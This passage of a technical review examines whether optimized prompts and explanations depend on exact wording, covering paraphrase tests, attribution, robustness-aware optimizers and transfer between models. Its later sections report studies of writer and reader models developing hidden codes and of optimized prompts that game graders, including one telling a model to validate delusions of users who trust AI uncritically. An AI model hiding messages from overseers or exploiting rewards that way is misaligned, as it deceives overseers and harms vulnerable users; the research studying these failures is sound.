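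A paraphrase can also test whether scores follow meaning. The researcher adds up the token scores for each instruction in the original and in a faithful paraphrase, then compares the sums. Suppose the rule to give exact values accounts for 0.30 of a total benefit of 0.50. If the reworded rule accounts for 0.28 of 0.48, the score has followed the meaning. If it accounts for only 0.05 of 0.25, the exact wording probably mattered. If the total benefit stays at 0.50 but most of it moves to another instruction, the two instructions may be redundant, or the scores may be unstable.

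### Meaning or exact token

A high attribution score for a word does not show whether its meaning or its exact token matters. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a model that predicted the type of answer a question called for. As expected, the phrase "how many" had high scores for numerical answers. But "charles" had a high score for yes-or-no answers, in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. The scores had the same form, and only people's knowledge of English made the first look sensible and the second accidental.

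A token can also matter because of its position. Melamed and colleagues deleted single tokens from ordinary sentences and their garbled twins, and measured the change in a small story-writing model's output as a KL divergence. Deleting the period from "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." had an effect of 17.8, compared with 1.1 for "Bob". In the garbled twin, the final exclamation mark scored 14.0 and the next highest token, "Timothy", scored 2.6. The period adds almost nothing to the sentence's meaning, but it marks the end of the sentence for the model.

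Replacing tokens with synonyms and with unrelated words can answer questions that attribution scores alone can't. The scores also reduce the number of edited texts this test needs, because they identify which tokens to replace. Trying 50 substitutes for each of the ten highest-scoring tokens takes 500 edited texts, regardless of the document's length.

### How models process garbled prompts

If an optimized prompt and a paraphrase of it in ordinary language produce similar activations (the numbers a model computes between its input and output), the prompt may work through its meaning.

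Melamed and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with garbled twins in 17 models of up to 3 billion parameters, plus their own story-writing model. They suggest the twins contain so many rare tokens because models have learned less about these tokens, which may therefore have a stronger effect during the search.

At each layer, the researchers selected the few activations that differed most between garbled and ordinary prompts and trained a simple classifier, called a sparse probe, on them. The probe distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy but performed close to chance at distinguishing ordinary prompts from random strings, so it seems to detect something other than strangeness.

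This does not mean that the garbled prompts work because of those activations. Setting the activations to zero changed the model's next-token predictions by about the same amount for both kinds of prompt in most layers, although the researchers had expected the garbled prompts to be more sensitive. In the instruction-trained models, each pair of prompts led to similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle and similar ones again at the end. A model can therefore represent two prompts differently and still give nearly the same output.

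Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, studied prompts optimized for a task score. Two small OPT models had to complete facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. The larger model scored 28.8% with human prompts, 46.1% with prompts from AutoPrompt, and 58.0% with optimized embeddings that correspond to no real tokens. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is to the model, was about 75 times as high for AutoPrompt's prompts as for the human ones.

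Different kinds of prompt activated different units inside the models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. In the larger model, pairs of human prompts that activated similar units also tended to give the same answers (a correlation of 0.60). For pairs of one human prompt and one AutoPrompt prompt, the correlation was only 0.13.

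To find out what the units do, Kervadec and colleagues looked for the words that activated them most. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while those typical of AutoPrompt's prompts responded to programming terms and symbols in the smaller model and to a mixture that included more ordinary words in the larger one. The researchers tentatively conclude that garbled prompts use less language-like parts of the network. But only four units in each model met their criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt's prompts, and the researchers do not know how these units help produce the right answer. AutoPrompt also failed almost completely on copies of the larger model with random parameters, so its prompts depend on something the model learned in training.

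### A paraphrase test inside the model

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) measured how changing the prompt alters a model's activations, and whether a paraphrase alters them in the same way. In one experiment, Llama3-8B read each of 1,920 short stories twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" At each layer, Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked for a single map that would turn the activations for the topic question into those for the emotion question for every story. They started with a map that adds the same vector to every story's activations, then tried more flexible ones.

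Adding a fixed vector explained the largest share of the change. Affine maps, which can also mix the activations, nearly reproduced how the emotion question arranged the stories relative to one another. The researchers also tested the maps by inserting the transformed activations into a model while it answered the original question. In a similar experiment with images, this changed one model's answer from "yes", meaning that there were people in the picture, to the number of people.

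For the paraphrase test, they reworded the emotion question in three ways. They fitted a map from the topic question to each rewording, then measured how well it predicted the activations for the original emotion question on new stories:

R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

X_A and X_B are the activations for the topic and emotion questions, and f is the map fitted to the rewording. In Llama3-8B, maps from the rewordings did nearly as well as maps from the original question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, which answered questions about the style of pictures, maps from the rewordings did nearly as well only in the deeper layers. Early layers thus seem to depend more on the wording, and later layers more on the question being asked.

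The test used ordinary questions and covered only two models, with three rewordings each. The same method could compare an optimized prompt with its starting prompt and several paraphrases. If paraphrases of a hand-written prompt reproduced its effect on the later layers but paraphrases of the optimized prompt did not, that would suggest the optimized prompt depends more on its wording.

A high R² would not guarantee that the gain survived, because a small part of the change can determine the answer. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte added only the fixed vector to Qwen3-VL's activations, the model still answered that there were people in one picture. With the affine map, it answered that there were four. Checking whether the gain remains still requires measuring the reader's task score with the paraphrase.

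## Using paraphrases inside the optimization loop

Paraphrasing a finished prompt can show that its gain depends on the wording, but only after the prompt has been selected. Scoring paraphrases of each candidate during the search can instead steer selection toward prompts that work in more than one wording.

### Average and worst-case objectives

An ordinary search selects the text z with the highest score S(z). If z₁ to z_K are paraphrases of z, a search can maximize their average score

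J_avg(z) = (1/K) Σ S(zₖ)

or their lowest score

J_worst(z) = min S(zₖ)

In this invented example, each objective selects a different prompt:

| Prompt | Score of own wording | Scores of four paraphrases | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 66, 64, 62, 60 | 63 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 79, 78, 77, 58 | 73 | 58 |
| C | 74 | 72, 71, 70, 69 | 70.5 | 69 |

An ordinary search selects A, whose score drops by about 20 points when anyone rewords it. The average objective selects B and the worst-case objective selects C. C is the safer choice if one bad rewording would be harmful, for instance if several hospitals will each adapt the prompt. But the paraphrase of B that scored 58 needs checking. If it left out an instruction, the worst-case objective rules out B because of the paraphraser's mistake. The average objective also includes that score, but gives it only a quarter of the weight.

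Noise also distorts the lowest score more than the mean. If four paraphrases are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the lowest will be about 5 points too low on average. The mean of the four is unbiased, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The lowest score tends to fall further as paraphrases are added, so it is comparable only between candidates with the same number of paraphrases.

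### How TARE works

TARE, an optimizer introduced by Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, uses the worst-case objective. It adapts a technique for training neural networks that looks for parameters whose close neighbors also perform well. One round goes as follows, with the settings from the experiments:

1. A language model writes three slightly different versions of the current prompt. Its instructions are to preserve the prompt's intent but to look for versions that might perform worse.
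2. The reader attempts three training tasks with each version, and the search picks the version that does worst.
3. An evaluator model comments on the responses to that version. An optimizer model then sees the current prompt, the worst version, the scores of both and the comments, and proposes one repaired prompt.
4. The search generates three new paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the repaired one, and scores them on the same tasks. It prefers the prompt whose worst paraphrase scores higher.
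5. The search accepts the change only if the new worst paraphrase does at least as well as the previous one on separate validation tasks. Otherwise, it samples more paraphrases in the next round or keeps them closer to the prompt.

Steps 2 and 4 take 27 reader calls in each of the 12 rounds (nine paraphrases on three tasks each), compared with 6 for a search that scores only the current and repaired prompts. The published cost formula leaves out validation, which could easily take more calls than the rest. On one benchmark the validation set has 100 tasks, so scoring a single paraphrase on all of them takes 100 calls.

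Three tasks are too few to identify the worst paraphrase reliably. In the paper's example of a repair request, the "perturbed" version scores the same as the original on all three tasks. It also leaves out the instruction "Think step by step", so it isn't a faithful paraphrase.

### How ATARE limits changes

A variant called ATARE changes some parts of the prompt more than others. A language model first sorts the prompt into constraints (such as output rules and prohibitions), method (such as "think step by step") and style (such as a persona). The paraphraser may then change constraints only minimally, such as by replacing "only" with "just", but it may change the method moderately and rewrite the style freely. For example, it can turn a "helpful counting assistant" into a "cheerful counter", but it must keep the rule to give only the final number.

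In the paper's notation, a paraphrase p′ of prompt p is allowed if

‖W · Δ(p, p′)‖ ≤ ρ

where Δ lists how much each part changed, W holds a weight for each part, and ρ is the limit. The chance of editing part j is proportional to (1/wⱼ)^β, where β is at least 1. With invented weights of 4 for constraints, 2 for method and 1 for style, and β = 1, the paraphraser would edit constraints 14% of the time, method 29% and style 57%. In practice, the paraphraser follows written instructions for the three tiers.

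An earlier version of the paper (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) described learning each part's weight from the largest loss that followed a change to that part. The later version uses the tiers as a shortcut, assuming that constraints are the most sensitive and style the least.

This makes meaning less likely to drift, but it also means ATARE tests constraints the least, even though it assumes they are the most sensitive to rewording. If a prompt works only because of the exact phrasing of its output rule, ATARE may never detect that.

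### What the TARE experiments measured

Wan and colleagues tested prompts for five reader models, including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, on three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and on GSM8K. Either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as paraphraser, evaluator and optimizer. The table shows the average of the five readers' published accuracy scores with GPT-4o in those roles. Revolve is an optimization method that tracks how responses change between rounds.

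| Benchmark | "Think step by step" | TextGrad | Revolve | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 84.0% | 87.9% | 88.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Working out a schedule | 87.4% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 75.0% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% |

Over all four benchmarks, TARE beat TextGrad by 2.3 points and ATARE beat it by 3.6. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o, the leads were 2.9 and 3.7 points.

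All of these figures are for the final prompt without paraphrasing. The paper concludes that its prompts "preserve accuracy under paraphrasing", but it does not report accuracy on paraphrases of the finished prompts from TARE or the other optimizers. The higher scores could come from greater robustness, the extra reader calls, or feedback on a wider range of failures. A fairer comparison would give TextGrad the same number of calls as TARE and then test paraphrases of both finished prompts.

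The ablations have the same limitation. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the search for bad paraphrases, the optimizer that sees both versions, or the validation step. Using Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4o as the paraphraser or the optimizer lowered accuracy by less than 5% in every case but one.

The researchers also varied the number of paraphrases in step 2 or step 4 from one to eight, keeping the other at three. Accuracy rose slightly up to three and then leveled off. With only one paraphrase per candidate in step 4, the score comes from a single sampled rewording, so there is no worst case to find. Accuracy was only slightly lower in that setting, so selecting by the worst of several paraphrases may not be what makes TARE work.

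### An optimizer that uses the average

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, built a search for prompts that extract information from medical records. They argue that different teams will inevitably edit such prompts. They also found that prompts with similar accuracy on the same model can differ greatly in stability, so a search for accuracy alone cannot be relied on to find stable ones. Their objective is

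J(z) = 0.5 · accuracy − 0.5 · flip rate

The flip rate is the share of answers that change when a language model rewords the prompt, averaged over three rewordings. One study compared a prompt search that optimized for both accuracy and a low flip rate with a search for accuracy alone, using three models and three tasks. The flip rate was lower with the combined search in eight of the nine model-task pairs. On average, it fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, while accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%.

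The largest improvement in stability shows a weakness of this objective. When Llama-4 Maverick judged whether a patient's chart supported an instruction, the flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 52.7%. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" every time would have a flip rate of zero, so part of the improvement may come from the model giving the same answer more often, whatever the chart says.

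Flip rates also don't show how accurate the rewordings are, because a flip can correct a wrong answer. The average accuracy of the rewordings could be anywhere from 32% to 94% for the accuracy-only Llama prompt, and from 49% to 56% for the stable prompt. J_avg avoids this problem by rewarding right answers under every wording, rather than unchanged answers. Each search also seems to have used the same 50 examples to choose prompts and to report the final scores, so selection may have made both prompts' scores look better than they would on new examples.

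None of these studies compares average and worst-case selection within the same optimizer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a similar choice in training a model's parameters. Training on worst-case alterations strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training, while adding altered copies of examples improves robustness to natural variation and requires few resources. If prompts behave similarly, selecting by the average score over varied paraphrases is a sensible default, with the worst score reported beside it.

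Several related methods have different aims:

- *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) uses a paraphraser to propose new candidates. This widens the search but does not reward a candidate for surviving rewording.
- PGO, from *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (2024), looks for prompts that still work when the task inputs contain errors or other changes.
- *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains the reader on the worst paraphrases of users' questions. This raised its worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points, but it produces a different reader instead of a better prompt.

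### Rewording explanations before the reader sees them

Exact wording is a particular concern when one model learns to write explanations and another learns to read them, because the two can develop a private code. Natural language autoencoders, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have this structure. A writer model describes another model's activations h in a text z, and a reader model tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The writer's reward is

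r = −‖h − reader(z)‖²

The researchers point out that nothing in this objective requires z to be readable or even related in meaning to h. To keep the text readable, they first train both models on ordinary summaries and then penalize the writer for moving too far from its starting behavior. Like the fluency penalty used on evil twins, this favors normal-looking text, which can still contain a code.

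A paraphraser between the writer and reader models would weaken a code that depends on particular words. Suppose the two models have come to use an unnecessary "indeed" as a signal, and seeing it raises the reader's score by 10 points. If the paraphraser's output contains "indeed" 6% of the time when the original did and 1% of the time when it didn't, writing the word raises the expected score by only (0.06 − 0.01) × 10 = 0.5 points. Even a small penalty for odd wording would outweigh that. More generally, if the paraphraser produces the same rewordings with the same probabilities from two explanations, the writer earns the same expected reward for either.

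One rewording per explanation is enough, since training averages over many explanations. The reader should also be trained on the reworded texts, so that its training data includes their style. Using a paraphraser from another model family is especially important here, because the writer and reader in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' setup both start as copies of the model being explained.

Paraphrasing can't remove a code that consists of false content. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained writers and readers on artificial stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template, so the true content was always known. In all five standard runs, the writer-reader pairs developed codes in which the reader relied on false statements. For example, a writer might say "mirror" whenever the story contains a key. A faithful paraphraser would preserve the mention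 of a mirror, so the reader could still infer that the story contains a key.

A separately trained reader revealed these codes. The original readers depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected slots, but the separately trained reader depended on only 8% to 23%, though it still used true claims. The result was similar when that reader had learned from sentences with different phrasing and order.

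Dingeto also tested a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its reconstruction score held up when the text was paraphrased, so it did not depend on exact phrasing, but it fell sharply when the content words were masked. Changing a specific claim had a detectable effect only about 2% of the time. That figure is probably an underestimate because the test is not very sensitive, but it suggests that the reader relied mostly on the text's general subject.

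Both studies tested explanations after training. Neither trained a writer and reader with a paraphraser between them, so they provide no direct evidence that doing so prevents codes or keeps explanations useful.

### Training on one test and measuring another

Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted July 2026), provides indirect evidence on whether other training objectives make explanations robust to paraphrase. It includes *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer.

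They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each question and scored them on one faithfulness test. They then trained the model on the best-scoring reasoning and measured the result on other tests. In some runs, they also trained it to avoid the worst-scoring reasoning. Three of the tests damage the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with filler, which should make a faithful model less sure of its answer. The paraphrase test, which Lanham and colleagues also used, rewords the reasoning, which should leave a faithful model's confidence unchanged.

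When Sun and colleagues trained models on one of the other three tests, the paraphrase result improved in 19 of 36 cases, about what chance would give. The results for cutting reasoning short and for filler each improved in 28 of 36 cases when models were trained on a different test. Training for the inserted-mistake test made the paraphrase result worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this training makes models more sensitive to any change, including harmless ones. A check of ten cases in the thesis found that the paraphrases generally kept the original meaning.

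The evidence for a conflict is weak, because random changes would produce at least 8 declines in 12 about 19% of the time. The effects were also small. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, rewording shifted the probability of the original answer by 2.2 percentage points before training. After training, the shift was 3.8 points when training targeted the inserted-mistake test, 1.2 when it targeted the paraphrase test and 0.4 when it targeted the test that cuts reasoning short.

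The study changed the parameters of a model that reads its own reasoning, so it is weak evidence about text optimized for a fixed reader. Still, its results suggest that optimizing for something else won't reliably produce robustness to paraphrase.

### How the search can go wrong

A search that always uses the same paraphraser can overfit to it, because the search rewards texts that survive that model's habits. One of the published TARE rewordings shares no five-word sequence with the original, but 18 of its 27 words come from the original and the sentences stay in the same order. A quirk that depends on those words or that order could survive every round. TARE also uses the same model to paraphrase, evaluate and repair, so a habit shared across those steps is more likely to go unnoticed.

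**Drift in meaning.** TARE uses a paraphraser prompted to write versions that may perform worse, which it can easily do by dropping a useful instruction. The worst-case objective then tends to select that version, and the optimizer fixes a problem that the original never had. After several rounds, the prompt's requirements may have changed. Checking that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning before scoring it reduces this risk, as does comparing the final prompt with the first.

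Optimizing for the worst-case gain across paraphrases can favor bland prompts. Rewording a prompt such as "Answer carefully" changes its effect very little. If it adds 2 points in every wording, it will score higher than detailed advice that adds 10 points in four wordings and 1 in the fifth. Requiring a minimum gain in the original wording excludes prompts that are stable only because they have little effect.

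A paraphraser may change a file path, function name or JSON field that has to be exact. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) prevents this by replacing the question, file paths and format requirements with placeholders, rewording the instructions around them, then restoring the original strings. A program can check that every placeholder is still there after the rewording. But the search never tests whether the protected text depends on quirks of wording, so it is best to protect only the strings that must stay exact, not the sentences around them.

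### The final test with a held-out paraphraser

The search selects text that scores well on the paraphrases it uses, so those scores are biased upward, as are scores on the tasks it uses. New rewordings from the same paraphraser remove some of that bias, but they can't reveal overfitting to the way that paraphraser tends to word things. The final test therefore needs fresh tasks and a paraphraser that the search never used, preferably from another company.

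In this invented example, the starting prompt scores 60:

| Search | Own wording | New rewordings, same paraphraser | Rewordings, held-out paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 70 | 69 |
| With paraphrases | 78 | 77 | 71 |

The second prompt keeps 94% of its gain when reworded by the paraphraser used in the search, while the first keeps 50%. With the held-out paraphraser, the second keeps 61% and the first 45%. Using paraphrases in the search did help, but most of the apparent improvement was specific to the search's paraphraser. If the researchers revise the prompt because of this result, the second paraphraser is no longer held out, and the next final test needs a different one.

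## Whether surviving an edit predicts benefit to other readers

Testing a prompt with a held-out paraphraser shows how well it works in new words, but only for the same reader model. Readability and benefit to another model or a person are separate properties. A text is readable if a person can tell from it what the reader is supposed to do. It survives paraphrase if faithful rewordings keep its gain with the original reader. It transfers if the same wording raises the score of a reader it wasn't optimized for. The paraphrase and transfer tests vary different things, so a text can pass one and fail the other.

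### Cases where the properties come apart

The unreadable strings in *Prompts have evil twins* often work on other models, while the fluent prompts that *Spurious Prompts* found for OLMo-3-7B mostly transferred poorly.

There is little direct evidence on whether text that survives an edit is more likely to help other models, because researchers rarely test both on the same text. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested both, using shuffling as the edit, but found only weak evidence that robust prompts transfer better.

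*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested whether prompts cut down for one model also work on others. For each of six models, the researchers cut the worked example in a prompt to a minimal version, then gave it to the other five models. The versions from Gemma-2-9B scored an average of 96.7% on the other models, on a measure of how well outputs met the task's constraints. The version from Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. Longer minimal versions tended to transfer better, so surviving a drastic cut on the source model predicted worse transfer. This is probably because heavy cutting removes content that the source model can do without but others need.

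In a larger transfer test, Lesort and colleagues took their best chess prompt for each of seven models and gave it unchanged to seven other models, using 559 puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. A large gain on the original model did not predict transfer. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, which solved 7.3% of the puzzles with the starting prompt, raised the scores of all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%.

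Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the same puzzles, which probably inflates the gain on the original model more than the gains on others. This can make the prompts look more model-specific than they are.

Prompts optimized for one model don't always help others. In *No Loss, No Gain*, prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged prompts among eleven models on 400 difficult questions about whether one text implies another. On average, a prompt optimized for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4%.

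### A test of model-specific reasoning

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) argue in *Beyond the Answer* that optimized prompts often contain "local" logic, meaning reasoning strategies that suit one model and fail on others. They ran a simplified version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 on proving algebra theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and on answering GPQA's science questions. They then gave the prompts to GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

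They compared four prompts for each task: a simple hand-written one, a longer hand-written one with instructions to think step by step, GEPA's starting prompt and GEPA's final prompt. Every published score is a multiple of 1/36, so each test seems to have had 36 items. The table converts the percentages into correct answers out of 36.

| Task and reader | Simple | Step-by-step | GEPA start | GEPA final |
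|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 35 | 33 | 36 |
| Algebra: GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| Algebra: GLM 5 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Algebra: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| GPQA: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| GPQA: GPT-5.4-mini | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| GPQA: GLM 5 | 33 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| GPQA: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains do not reliably transfer. But across the two tasks, the final prompts produced 5 more correct answers than the starting prompts on both DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini, 2 more on GLM 5, and the same number on Claude. DeepSeek had little room to improve, since it got all 36 proofs right with the final prompt.

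The hand-written step-by-step prompt beat GEPA's final prompt for GLM 5 on algebra and for Claude on both tasks, each time by a single answer. The step-by-step algebra prompt also shares much of its text with GEPA's final prompt, including a procedure for theorems that turn out to be false. If it borrowed that text from GEPA's prompt, its good results are evidence for transfer.

The measured gain depends on the baseline here too. GEPA's starting prompt for algebra was already more than a page of Lean advice. With the simple prompt as the baseline, Claude gained 7 proofs, more than any other model.

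Even the gain on DeepSeek could be noise. It rose from 33 to all 36 proofs, so three results changed, all for the better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The paper does not mention a separate test set, and the final algebra prompt contains pieces of specific problems, such as a pair of equations with the solution z = 7. If the search used the same 36 items, selection would inflate DeepSeek's scores in particular.

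The study therefore doesn't show that the prompts contain model-specific reasoning. Much of the algebra prompt is about Lean rather than DeepSeek. For example, it includes a warning that a tactic for inequalities does not work on complex numbers, which is true whichever model writes the proof. A better test would compare different models' gains on new items. If the prompt changes the outcome on 12% of items, detecting a 10-point difference between two models' gains would take about 190 items.

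### Explanations passed between models and people

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested whether explanations of single problems transfer between models. They took one model's reasoning about a problem, used another model to remove any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted the rest into a third model's response as if that model had written it. The five models they tested had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

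On 100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench, sharing reasoning raised agreement between two models' answers from 25% to as much as 66%. Much of that agreement was on wrong answers, so agreement does not by itself show benefit. The table shows accuracy for each reader.

| Reasoning supplied | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
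| From Nemotron | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| From GPT-OSS | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| From QwQ | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% |

QwQ's reasoning more than tripled the accuracy of the smallest model, but GPT-OSS did better with no supplied reasoning. Nemotron's reasoning lowered the accuracy of every other model. Some of the benefit to weak models may come from copying the last number in the calculation.

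Training a model to improve its own accuracy can also increase readers' agreement without making them more accurate. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the medical task, which raised its accuracy from 11% to 18%. When five other models received its reasoning, their agreement rose from 11% before training to 39% after, but their average accuracy barely changed (30% to 29%). With a small Llama model, both rose.

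Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also took part in the study, each rating explanations of five problems for clarity, ease of following and confidence in having understood them. Explanations that produced more agreement between models tended to get higher ratings, but this compares only four sources of explanations. The participants did not use the explanations to solve anything, because many lacked the medical knowledge, so the ratings measure how readable the explanations seemed rather than whether they help people.

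A direct test would randomly assign people to receive the optimized text, a paraphrase, a placebo or nothing, then score their work on the same tasks. It would also need people who don't already know the content, or there would be no gain to measure.

### Why useful content may not transfer

A reader that has already learned a text's content doesn't benefit from being given the text. This may be why GPT-OSS didn't benefit from the other models' reasoning. Researchers can check this by running the new reader without the text and seeing whether it already follows the advice in the text.

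Different models may need different advice. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt optimized for Gemini raised Claude's score from 57.6 to 58.4 but cut Qwen3-8B's from 50.7 to 23.6. The small model began to miss most errors. A warning against unnecessary corrections could cause this by helping a model that corrects too much but making a cautious one stop correcting. Similarly, in the chess study, adding solved puzzles chosen separately for each model raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 8.5.

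A reader may also understand the advice but be unable to carry it out. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) notes that a model needs enough reasoning ability to follow detailed instructions. Its transfer test went from a weaker model, Gemini Flash, to a stronger one, Gemini Pro. On a bracket-matching task, a method that writes prompts for Flash raised Pro's score from 72.5% to 80%. Flash itself reached 91%, so Pro's lower score is unlikely to be due to a lack of ability. Pro may have needed different instructions.

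To separate these causes, researchers can ask the new reader questions about the original text and then optimize a new one for that reader. If the reader answers correctly but no text helps, its ability is probably the limit. If a text with different advice helps, the original advice did not suit it. Because a failure to transfer can have these other causes, it is weak evidence that a text depends on wording quirks.

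### When the content exploits the grader

A text can be readable, survive paraphrase and transfer because it clearly states how to get a higher score without doing the task better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that used vocabulary a judge model scored higher. The share of responses passing the judge's check on their rationale rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

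Advice can also be correct and usable by any capable agent, but help only on one benchmark. For example, one of GEPA's prompts in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* has lessons for individual benchmark tasks, with exact file paths and, for one task, the strings the grader checks for in a program's output.

Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), studied such exploits deliberately. They ran GEPA in three settings with flawed rewards:

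- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint toward a wrong answer, and the reward favored following the hint.
- The model built chains of words linked by common phrases, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", then criticized its own work. Admitting flaws could lead the grader to reject a link.
- The reward favored agreeing with users' delusions, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically.

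GEPA's prompt for the third setting explicitly instructs the model to check the user's history, debunk the suspicions of people who consult professionals, and validate those of people who act on advice without review. Biddulph and Carroll also trained models by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. At similar rates of exploitation, the optimized prompts described the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did.

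They then had a language model delete the unwanted instructions. This lowered the flawed reward and generally improved performance on the intended goal. The method is a component ablation scored on both the reward used in the search and the goal the researchers intended. A paraphrase test measures only the search reward, so it would count a faithfully reworded exploit as a success.

Reading the prompt is not always enough to find an exploit. In a few cases, leftover instructions caused some exploitation even without the main description of the exploit. If a model already exploits the reward without being told to, the search does not favor prompts that describe the exploit. The settings were also built to have obvious flaws, and optimized prompts may describe subtler exploits less clearly.

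### One document through every test

Suppose a search produces a skill document for checking travel expense claims. It contains facts about the travel policy, a checking procedure, a rule to reject unclear claims, and output rules. In the search, the model scored 80 with the document and 60 without it. The table shows the results of testing the document on 1,000 new claims, with the tests roughly in order of how much work they take. All scores after the second row use a lenient grader.

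| Test | New model calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score the reader with and without the document | 2,000 | 76 with, 60 without |
| Rescore the saved answers leniently | 0 | 76 with, 63 without |
| Turn the layout into plain sentences | 1,000 | 76 |
| Try a second reader from another company | 2,000 | 79 with, 70 without |
| Try three placebos | 3,000 | 63 on average |
| Delete each of the four parts | 4,000 | Loses 4 without the policy facts, 4 without the procedure, 5 without the rejection rule, 0 without the output rules |
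| Shuffle the parts into five orders | 5,000 | 76 on average |
| Paraphrase three times, test on both readers, and do the same to a hand-written document with the original reader | 10,000 | Original reader 71, second reader 79; the hand-written document loses 1 |
| Compute attribution scores and replace the top words | About 20,000 | Replacing "line by line" loses 4 |

Of the search's 20 reported points, 4 came from selection and 3 from correct answers that the strict grader had rejected. Layout, length and section order had no measurable effect. If the document changes the outcome on about 12% of claims, the standard error of a difference is about 1.1 points. The losses of 4 and 5 points are therefore distinguishable from noise, but the hand-written document's loss of 1 point is not.

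The paraphrases lowered the original reader's score by 5 points and did not change the second reader's, so they probably kept the content. Attribution points to the phrase "line by line" in the procedure, and even "one line at a time" did not work as well. Restoring the original phrase in the paraphrases brought the original reader's score back to 75, so about 4 of its points depend on that phrase. The second reader gains from the policy facts and the rejection rule.

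80% of the claims in this benchmark should be rejected, so a reader that follows the rule "reject when unsure" will often be right. On a new set with equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, deleting that rule raises the score by 3 points. The rule is readable, survives paraphrase and helps both readers on the original benchmark, but it can lead an office to reject valid claims.

The most expensive test would give half of a group of clerks the document without that rule. If the clerks already know the travel policy, the rule will probably not help them, even though it helps both models.

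For other texts, the results may fit one or more of these patterns:

| Pattern of results | Best-supported explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears on fresh tasks | Selection effect | Whether the fresh tasks are harder |
| A placebo gives a similar gain | Layout, length or added text | Strip the format and vary the length |
| The gain disappears under lenient grading | Output rules that suit the grader | Whether users need that output format |
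| Paraphrases keep the gain, and a second reader also gains | Useful content or a shared exploit | An independent measure of quality |
| Paraphrases keep the gain, but a second reader does not gain | Content that suits only the original reader | What the second reader already knows and can do |
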